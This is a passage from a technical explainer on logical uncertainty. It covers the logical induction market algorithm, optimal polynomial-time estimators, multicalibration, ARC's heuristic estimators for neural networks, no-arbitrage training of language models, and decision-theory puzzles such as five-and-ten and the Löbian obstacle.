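The strategy in the top row buys below 0.10 and sells above it, which forces the price to 0.10. A strategy that always buys pushes the price up to 1. The bottom row combines two traders who disagree, one trading twice as heavily as the other. The price settles at 0.30, where the heavier trader buys the fifth of a share that the lighter one sells. This price is the average of 0.10 and 0.40, with 0.40 given twice the weight.

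With many sentences, the demand for one share can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point still exists if the adjustment is continuous, so traders must use continuous strategies. Suppose a sentence is "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader without this restriction could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell whenever it is 50 cents or more, since the sentence is then false. This trader would profit at any price. A trader with a continuous strategy has to shift gradually from buying to selling, and so does neither at some price in between.

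The exact fixed point may not be a fraction that a computer can write down, so MarketMaker tries sets of prices in turn until it finds one at which the strategy for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The daily limits are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, so the strategy's total gain stays below one dollar.

### Combining every trader into one

MarketMaker can defend against only one strategy a day, but there are infinitely many traders. The other two components combine them.

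Budgeter limits what a trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and has already lost $3 in one plausible world, leaving $2. If its next trade could lose $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the trade. It makes the same calculation for every plausible world and applies the largest cut. It doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses would never have reached its budget.

TradingFirm lists every polynomial-time trader by pairing every program with every possible time limit and counting a program as trading nothing if it misses its limit. On day n it combines the first n traders on the list. There is no way to know how much money a trader needs to risk, so TradingFirm includes each trader with a budget of $1, again with a budget of $2, and so on. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink so quickly that all the traders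 together can lose at most $2.

Each day, the algorithm does the following:

1. TradingFirm combines the traders' strategies, after Budgeter has cut them where necessary.
2. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the combined strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.
3. The reasoner publishes these prices as its probabilities for the day.

No trader can exploit the resulting market. Suppose the third trader on the list could do so without ever losing as much as $5. TradingFirm includes it with a budget of $5 and a weight of 2^(−8), or 1/256. If this trader gained $1,000 in some plausible world, it would add about $3.90 to the firm's profit. The other traders could lose the firm at most $2 in total, so the firm would be at least $1.90 ahead. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so this can't happen. By the same arithmetic, the trader can never gain more than $768. Every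 trader on the list has some limit of this kind.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to satisfy only two of their seventeen requirements, computability and resistance to realistic bookies. They then proved that formal versions of ten others follow from the criterion. The algorithm starts with no understanding of arithmetic. The deductive process might supply only the information that sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true and that sentence 8,517 is false. Everything else comes from traders that profit when the prices miss a pattern.

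Provability induction is the theorem about patterns in what is provable. Suppose a polynomial-time program can list sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, all of which are theorems. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows,

however long the proofs are. Writing the sentences down must be quick, but proving them need not be.

For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program to the end proves it for any particular input. The logical inductor comes to give a probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the run would take until day 2^n. If it didn't, a trader could buy shares in these claims whenever they were priced too low and collect the payout as each run finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's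 unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

The criterion also requires the prices of related claims to become consistent. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must approach a total of 1, even while nobody can tell which is right. If each group in a series contains seven claims, exactly three of them true, the prices in each group must approach a total of 3. Inductive coherence required the same consistency. The logical inductor combines it with learning from frequencies, so it can handle cases that need both, such as the choice between quicksort and mergesort.

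Similar results hold for programs that may never stop. If a quick method lists programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect them to halt long before it could finish running them. When the axioms can't prove that a program runs forever, traders keep the inductor from becoming certain that it does. If the price of "this program halts" kept falling towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar but would own more and more shares, all of which pay out in some plausible world.

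The inductor does learn not to expect such a program to halt by any computable deadline, even one as generous as Ack(n, n) steps. As n grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth program halts before its deadline" approaches 0. Similarly, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, its probability that a search of a given length will find no contradiction approaches 1, but its probability that no contradiction exists does not.

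### Frequencies and calibration

A logical inductor's prices for a series of claims approach the frequency with which the claims are true if the series looks random to efficient methods. This means that every efficient rule for picking out some of the claims, even one based on the inductor's own prices, selects a group in which the same share is true. If the digits of pi at positions Ack(n, n) are random in this sense, the probability of a 7 approaches 10%. As with the Benford test, nobody has proved that the digits meet this condition.

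The calibration theorem says that if the inductor gives a probability near 80% to infinitely many claims in a series, and the share of them that is true settles down, that share settles near 80%. This guarantee is limited because the share may never settle. Suppose a single distant digit of pi decides one claim, a second digit decides the next 10, a third decides the next 100, and so on, with each claim true if its digit is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every claim 50%. If the block of 1,000 claims turns out true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true. If the next 10,000 are then false, at most 10% are. The reasoner looks badly calibrated both times, although 50% was the right probability throughout.

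Another theorem shows that the inductor learns to give claims like these a probability of 50% if the digits are unpredictable. A third shows that the inductor's average error approaches zero when an efficient program can determine whether each claim is true before the inductor assigns a probability to the next.

Calibration alone is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can raise the average by giving 80% to a few claims she is sure of. The criterion rules out such tricks in the long run. A trader could buy the sure claims at 80 cents and profit, so no efficient rule can keep picking out a group of claims that the inductor prices too low.

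### Probabilities about its own probabilities

Because the algorithm is a program, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, such as "on day n, the price of φ is above 0.7". Given one such sentence for each day n, the algorithm learns to assign it a probability near 1 on that day if it is true and near 0 if it is false. The theorem allows mistakes when the price of φ is extremely close to 0.7.

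That exception lets the inductor deal with paradoxes. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence that says "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If its price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The prices therefore approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side each will fall on. Over many days, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

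The inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. If it gave a claim 40% today while expecting to give it 70% next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Its current probability therefore approaches the expected value of its later one. Roughly stated, a further theorem shows that if the inductor supposes it will one day give a claim at least 95%, it should give the claim at least 95% on that supposition. It may currently consider the claim unlikely, but it treats later confidence as evidence that it will have found good reasons.

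This trust has a sensible exception, shown by the sentence "next week my price will be below 50 cents". If next week's price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so its probability conditional on that price should be near 0 rather than 50%. The theorem allows this because it uses gradual thresholds. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

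### No guarantee for any particular day

Nearly all these theorems describe what happens eventually, to long series of claims. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a single bad day can't give a trader unlimited gains. Early prices can be absurd even if nobody alters them. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" works gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% on day 17 but gives ψ only 1%. The usual rule for conditional probability divides the first number by the second, which would give φ a probability of 1,200% if ψ is true, so Garrabrant and colleagues had to cap the result at 100%.

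The theorems also don't determine how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture. They imply that a logical inductor's probability for the conjecture will converge, and that the limit will be 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture, but they don't specify what the probability should be today.

No program can take any sentence and any margin and name a day after which the price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. If such a program existed, one could test whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, which it will find if the sentence is a theorem. The second looks for a day, after the deadline for some margin, on which the price is still too low. It will find one if the sentence is not a theorem, because the price then settles below 1. One of the searches would therefore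 always finish and give the right answer, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a theory strong enough to describe computation.

The proof that the algorithm works allows very long delays before prices are corrected. Suppose a trader gains $0.15 a day, with no risk of loss, by selling a claim and its negation. If it is 30th on TradingFirm's list, the proof guarantees only that it gains less than about $6.4 billion, which would take 43 billion days. If the list is ordered by program length, a trader with a 100-bit program could be in about 10^30th place. An actual market might correct its prices much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

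### Running time and the choice of questions

Each day of this market also takes an enormous amount of computation. If the combined strategy trades in 60 sentences, MarketMaker may have to check more than 10^18 combinations of true and false for each set of prices it tries. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote the algorithm to make the proofs clear. They left its running time largely unspecified, since the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Stricter time limits for the traders would make the inductor faster, but it would then miss more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how quickly prices can converge for a given running time.

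Even a faster logical inductor could not choose which claims to work on, because it assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders bet on. A program that must pick one of two methods for a large job needs a good estimate of a single running time. The logical inductor has no way to concentrate on estimating that running time, or to judge whether another day of computation is worthwhile.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their own account "ultimately impractical" and said it should be compared with Solomonoff induction, not with the fast approximations that engineers use in Bayesian networks. In the limit, a logical inductor can also predict sequences of observations, and it gives any such sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it.

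Garrabrant et al. hoped that their algorithm would be useful in the same way as Solomonoff's. Many practical programs use his basic approach of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones. An ordinary predictor contributes a forecast, but a trader can improve the prices just by spotting that two of them conflict. This seems the part most likely to carry over to practical systems, since checking for one kind of conflict can take very little computation, even though running the full market takes far more.

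At least one complete Python implementation exists, written to explain the theory to programmers. *Bounded Oracle Induction* later rebuilt the algorithm using a limited form of reflective oracle, a device that lets an idealised agent reason about others like itself. Reflective oracles rely on a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem, so the two constructions have much in common. The new version no longer separates the program that writes a trading strategy from the strategy itself. The result about deadlines still applies to both projects, because it holds for every logical inductor regardless of the algorithm.

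## Which other formal methods exist, and have any been applied to real models?

Logical induction is far too slow for practical use. Other methods are designed to do less. Some average over a batch of similar questions, some defend against only a few types of bet, and some estimate a single quantity from arguments that a person or program supplies. Researchers have applied several of these methods to neural networks, though mostly small ones.

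### Estimates that no fast program can improve

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 odds against the number being prime. About one number in 16 of this size is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies its chance of being prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to just under 24%. At those odds, betting that the number is prime looks good, but the bet loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

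Kosoy's definition judges such an estimate by how well the method behind it does over many questions. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. For each whole number k there is a probability distribution over questions, which typically get harder as k grows. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

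E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E averages over the questions for that k, and ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. The left side is P's average Brier score, so no fast program can do noticeably better on average. Under suitable conditions, Kosoy proved, these estimates behave like probabilities. They are calibrated, they add up for claims that exclude each other, and they multiply for claims that are independent as far as any fast program can tell.

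A closely related condition can be read as a statement about traders. Suppose a fast program S buys S(x) shares in "the answer to x is yes" at the price P(x). Its average profit is

E[(f(x) − P(x)) × S(x)],

and the condition requires this to be close to zero for every such S. If some S that never trades more than one share earned δ on average, one could change P(x) to P(x) + δS(x) and lower the average squared error by at least δ². An estimator within 0.0001 of the best possible squared error can therefore lose at most a cent per question to any fast trader.

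An optimal estimator exists for a set of questions if a fast program can generate typical ones along with answers that are right on average. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and use them to answer questions about the product, such as "does the smaller factor end in a 3?" It can produce any number of these solved questions, although it can't factor a number that someone else supplies. Kosoy's estimator generates l⁴ solved questions and runs every program of up to l bits on all of them. It then answers the new question with the program that had the lowest squared error.

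With l = 20 bits, which is less than three characters of code, this takes about 340 billion runs. The total stays polynomial only because l grows logarithmically. Engineers do something similar when they train a network on solved problems, but gradient descent doesn't try every program, so Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply to the network. The paper contains proofs but no experiments on real models.

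Some series of claims have no optimal estimator. Suppose the only question for each k is whether the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is a 7. One rival program always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so for each k, one of them is exactly right. P has to do nearly as well as both when k is large, so it must be nearly certain of the right answer, which presumably no fast program can be. An estimator that always answered 10% would fail the definition, although a logical inductor learns to assign 10% if the digits look random. Kosoy avoids this problem by allowing the estimator a short hint for each k, supplied in advance, but the hint may be impossible to compute.

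### Calibration against a list of tests

Kosoy's condition covers every fast trader. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, computer scientists who study fairness in prediction, introduced a similar condition with a smaller set of traders. Their condition, multicalibration, requires estimates to be calibrated both overall and within every group on a chosen list. They had in mind risk scores for people, such as the chance of repaying a loan, but the definition works equally well for mathematical claims.

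Suppose a language model gives a probability of 70% to each of 1,000 claims that a program will finish within a second, and 700 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated. But half the programs contain nested loops, and only 250 of the claims about them are true, compared with 450 of the other 500. A bettor who can recognise a nested loop can sell bets on those programs at 70 cents each, paying out $1 if the claim is true, and gain an average of 20 cents per bet. Estimates of 50% for programs with nested loops and 90% for the rest would remove the bettor's profit.

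In symbols, p is multicalibrated to within α if

|E[(f(x) − p(x)) × S(x)]| ≤ α

for every S that equals 1 when x belongs to a particular group on the list and p(x) has a particular value, and equals 0 otherwise. These are the traders in Kosoy's condition, limited to buying or selling one share at a time in a group they can recognise.

A program can reach this state by repeated correction. It starts by giving every claim 50%, then repeatedly looks for a group and a value where the average error is too large and shifts those estimates. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least α², and that error starts at 0.25, so with α = 0.05 there can be at most 100 corrections. The hard part is finding a group that needs correction. A program can check a few hundred groups one by one, but if the list contains every group that a fast program could pick out, the search is as hard as a general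 learning problem for which nobody has a fast method.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced outcome indistinguishability in 2021, which frames the same aim as a guessing game. A tester sees a series of questions with answers. The answers are either all true or all generated by flipping biased coins that land on "yes" with the estimated probability p(x). The estimates pass if no test in the chosen class can tell the two cases apart. When the tests also have access to p(x), this requirement is essentially multicalibration. It suits logical uncertainty well because a fast test may be unable to distinguish the digits of pi, which are fixed, from rolls of a ten-sided die.

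Multicalibration has also been used on language models. In 2024 Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions from standard sets by similarity and by yes-or-no features that the models themselves identified. They then corrected the models' confidence in their answers. This too requires questions with known answers.

### Estimates that respond to arguments

A mathematician can reason about whether there are infinitely many twin primes even though she has no batch of similar solved conjectures to learn from. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked what rules such reasoning follows. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

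Among the numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and the count would grow without limit. The presumption of independence is the policy of multiplying probabilities like this until someone points out a connection between the events. One connection is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, so it is more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

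The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one number in every pair is even. The first estimate gave a probability of 1 to a false claim. Christiano and colleagues accepted this and said that such probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will find a missed connection.

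A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns its best estimate of the quantity based on those arguments. Consider a circuit with inputs x and y that are each 1 half the time. One gate computes "x and y", another computes "x and not y", and the output is 1 if either gate is 1. Each gate is 1 with probability 1/4. If the gates were independent, both would be 0 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the output would be 1 with probability 7/16. But the gates can't both be 1, because y can't be both 1 and 0. Given this argument, the estimator should add the two gates' probabilities and get the correct answer, 1/2.

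This is easy for two gates and hard in general. In a three-input example from the paper, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the true probability is 25%. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that presumes independence by default, accepts proofs, ignores irrelevant or repeated arguments, and estimates a sum by adding the estimates of its terms. They knew of none that met all these requirements, and their own best attempt for circuits often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

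Even an ideal estimator could be misled by valid arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can usually mislead the estimator on purpose, much as a selective prover can push some reasoners to almost any probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed, as a test, that once the estimator has seen a good argument, such as the one for twin primes, no further arguments should move its estimate far.

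A logical inductor shown this argument would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture until it had learned from experience that arguments of this type tend to give correct predictions. A working heuristic estimator would respond immediately, but nobody has proved that its estimates would be calibrated.

### Estimating what a neural network does

ARC has since concentrated on neural networks, where it can measure an estimate's accuracy. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the reason. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to see one. If the tester knew how the network worked, they could estimate the probability of each condition separately in a few million runs and multiply the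 results.

ARC conjectured that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's squared error, averaged over a range of related questions, should fall to at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this term, but uses it to mean that the estimator derives its estimate from the network's structure rather than by generalising from examples.

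Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for multilayer perceptrons with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of a multilayer perceptron takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and typically replaces negative results with 0. The task was to estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

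A single neuron illustrates the method. If its input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it outputs max(0, z), a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06. Other formulas give the variance of each output and how the outputs vary together. The next layer takes weighted sums of many such outputs, and these sums are again close to normal, so the program can repeat the calculation layer by layer. For more accuracy, it also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe how far the distribution departs from a normal one, up to some order K.

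Wu and colleagues tested networks with 256 neurons per layer. They found the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times. With two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, where the network has 327,680 weights, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small target errors, the method needs less arithmetic than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof requires smoother neurons than most of the experiments used. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on other steps.

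The results for rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would nearly always give an estimate of zero. It is less clear whether the method can improve training. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

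Trained networks are much harder because training gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
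| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet competitive with sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC worked out the error rate from a few operations on the weights, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For the largest, its researchers identified what five of the 16 neurons compute but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of accuracy. They said that matching sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough.

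ARC had earlier worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still. ARC then moved to simpler networks and has launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. Nobody has shown that these methods work on a leading language model.

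### Training a language model against bets

The method that has come closest to ordinary language models uses traders, an idea from logical induction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a September 2026 preprint by Daniel Dragonevskiy, trains a model so that certain traders can't make a guaranteed profit from its probabilities. Each bet covers at most k claims with a known logical relation. For k = 2, a trader can exploit inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim in two question formats. Checking all bets of a fixed size is practical, but no known method can check for complete coherence quickly in every case.

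The preprint argues that ordinary training causes some of the incoherence. Suppose 75% of the formal texts in a collection assert a claim, but only 25% of the informal ones do, and the rest deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 75% when asked formally and 25% when asked informally. If those probabilities set the prices of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, a bettor can buy the bet for 25 cents, sell it for 75, and keep 50 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data like this won't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

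In its main form, the method minimises

task loss + λ × (bettor's profit) + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions. With a total stake of one dollar, the bettor's profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2 for a claim and its negation, and half the difference in price for a claim in two formats. The last term is the Brier score on claims whose truth value t is known. Without it, a model can avoid all betting losses by assigning every claim a probability of 50%. In an early experiment that omitted this term, two of four runs became coherent but less accurate, and their answers to questions about chains of comparisons were no better than chance.

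Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times with the full formula. The control runs used only the task loss. Profits are in cents per dollar staked.

| Measure | Before training | Control | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | 23.7 | 28.2 | 0.15 |
| Profit from two question formats (mean) | 9.7 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
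| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

A further experiment removed the bettor but kept the Brier term. Profit from negations was 11.8 cents, so the Brier term accounted for some of the improvement on negations. Profit from question formats was 13.7 cents, no better than the control, so the improvement on question formats came from the bettor. The method also worked on a Phi model with 3.8 billion parameters. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, although other settings seemed to prevent this in a few later runs.

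These results need independent confirmation. The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and he kept the dated records of his planned tests himself. He had planned to abandon the project if existing models' median loss was below 5 cents, which it was for all four. He continued after finding larger losses between question formats, and disclosed this. The larger Qwen models achieved some of their low losses by being almost certain of nearly everything, which a test of coherence can't distinguish from good judgement.

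The method is also much narrower than logical induction, whose traders can profit from patterns in what gets proved. The bettors here can use only a few fixed relations and need a profit that is guaranteed when they bet. The experiments used claims about capitals, rivers and invented people, not unproved mathematics. A model trained this way might learn to give Goldbach's conjecture and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, but the bets would give it no reason to choose 95% and 5% over the reverse.

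### Single claims and finite time

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Does it hold at finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Average error over a distribution of questions | No, only as k grows without limit |
| Multicalibration | Average error within each group on a list | Yes, given enough solved questions |
| Heuristic estimators | No general guarantee; for random networks, average error over the choice of weights | No, the proofs concern growing width, though the measurements are at finite width |
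| Bounded Dutch books | Coherence of any particular set of claims with a known relation | Yes, if someone checks that set; training alone guarantees nothing for new claims |

Among the methods here, only bounded Dutch books offer a guarantee for particular claims at a particular time. Correcting the incoherence they reveal has a small but certain benefit. Suppose a model gives a claim 60% and its negation 55%. Lowering both by 7.5 points makes them coherent. The sum of their squared errors falls from 0.4625 to 0.45125 if the claim is true, and from 0.5625 to 0.55125 if it is false. The correction doesn't show whether the claim is true.

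A guarantee of accuracy for a single claim faces the problem of Kosoy's two rival programs. The claim has a definite answer, so either a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" will beat any estimate that expresses uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single unchecked proof therefore has to treat it as one of a group. She could use multicalibration to learn how often similar proofs have held up, if enough of them have since been checked. A heuristic argument could address the proof itself, but to know how far to trust that argument, she would need a record of how often similar arguments had been right.

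## What would a formal theory change for agents that reason about themselves and other programs?

An agent's expectations about its own actions help determine what it does, whereas a mathematician's confidence in a proof has no effect on whether the proof is correct. To choose between going left and going right, the agent has to predict what would happen in each case. But a deterministic agent is a program that can produce only one output on a given input. If that output is "left", the question "what if I went right?" supposes something logically impossible, which makes it a counterpossible.

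By the usual formula for conditional probability, the probability of a good result B if an agent takes action A is P(A and B)/P(A). This is 0/0, which is undefined, if the agent is certain that it won't take A. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is certain of this for every action but one, so it can't use the formula to compare its actions.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an offer that such an agent can't handle. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the 50 cents, it also knows that the other option is worth a dollar, so it takes that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, it knows that option is worth nothing, so it takes the 50 cents. Either way, what it "knew" about its own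 choice is false. An agent that is uncertain of its own output avoids this contradiction, but it can still badly misjudge the action it doesn't take.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant wrote this agent as a program that has its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent works as follows:

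1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars", with x greater than y.
2. If the search finds one, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0". Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds the proof, takes the 5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. "The agent takes the 10" is now false, and a false statement implies everything, including that the agent gets $0. The second half of S is therefore also true, which means that if S is provable, S is true.

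The agent's proof system can carry out this argument. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step in that proof is correct. The agent rejects the 10 because S assigns the 10 a value of $0, and S is true only because the agent rejects the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A longer search doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

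One proposed repair is to have the agent search for proofs about both bills, shortest first. It will quickly prove that taking the $10 bill pays $10, but if the world's code is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can be the shorter one. Another is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. That removes the 0/0, but the resulting estimates may be useless. Suppose an agent always goes left and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end in disaster, because it would be damaged at the time. If it goes left for that reason, it does so without considering what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact.

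### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

An agent faces the same difficulty when it reasons about programs that resemble it. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms, with identical inputs. Each copy is designed to maximize only its own score.

| This copy's move | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
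| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. Nothing that happens in one room affects the other, so the theory treats the other copy's move as fixed. Defecting then scores 3 instead of 2 if the other copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Both copies therefore defect and score 1 each.

If the comparison includes the logical link between the copies, the program should cooperate. Both copies run the same program on the same input, so they must make the same move. The only possible scores are therefore 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

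The argument extends to imperfect copies. If the other player makes the same move with probability q, cooperating scores 2q on average and defecting scores q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 75%. Demski and Garrabrant suggested that an agent's "logical control" over a similar program should drop sharply as the programs become less similar, but they had no rule for how sharply. Since q is a probability about what another program will output, a theory of logical uncertainty might supply it.

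A formal theory would not settle whether an agent ought to use q in this way. Philosophers have argued over that since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a smaller, visible sum. Causal theorists take both, because the closed box is already full or empty and leaving the smaller sum can't change that. Their opponents reply that players who leave the smaller sum end up richer. Causal theorists answer that this shows only that the predictor rewards irrational people.

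With exact copies, both sides must suppose something impossible. The causal theorist imagines defecting while the other copy cooperates, although one program can't give two outputs on one input. The opponent imagines the program giving an output it doesn't actually give. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that neither of the two standard decision theories describes an ideal that artificial systems could approximate. They recommended work on logical counterfactuals, which are rules for supposing that a program's output differs from its actual one.

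### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent may also have to judge a program whose actions it can't predict. Someone who could predict every move of a strong chess engine could play as well as the engine, so a designer who builds a better player than herself has to trust it without being able to predict its moves. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People solve an easy version of it all the time. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver plans her route through a new city and trusts her later self with the details.

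Suppose a parent program approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The parent can't foresee which actions these will be, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

If both programs use the same proof system, the parent is also guaranteeing its own proofs. To give that guarantee, the system must prove, for each action, that if the action is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the system then also proves that the action is safe, even if the action is setting fire to the laboratory. The parent's approval therefore wouldn't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle.

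The parent can still vouch for a weaker proof system. For example, the infinitely many standard axioms of set theory prove that any finite selection of them is consistent. But then each successor can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

Asking for less justification causes a different failure, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button, and it doesn't matter on which day. If it trusts its later selves without needing a reason, it can put the job off every day, confident that a later self will press the button, and never press it.

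The obstacle also arises outside formal mathematics, in the logics of knowledge and belief that economists and computer scientists use to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

One response is that no sensible agent would demand proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites an argument by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that a system dealing with the real world reasons far less efficiently by proof than with probabilities. The book adds that a proof about the world rests on assumptions about the environment and the agent's own memory, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical one. This seems right, and the question becomes whether an agent that reasons with probabilities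 can trust itself.

### What the self-trust theorem adds

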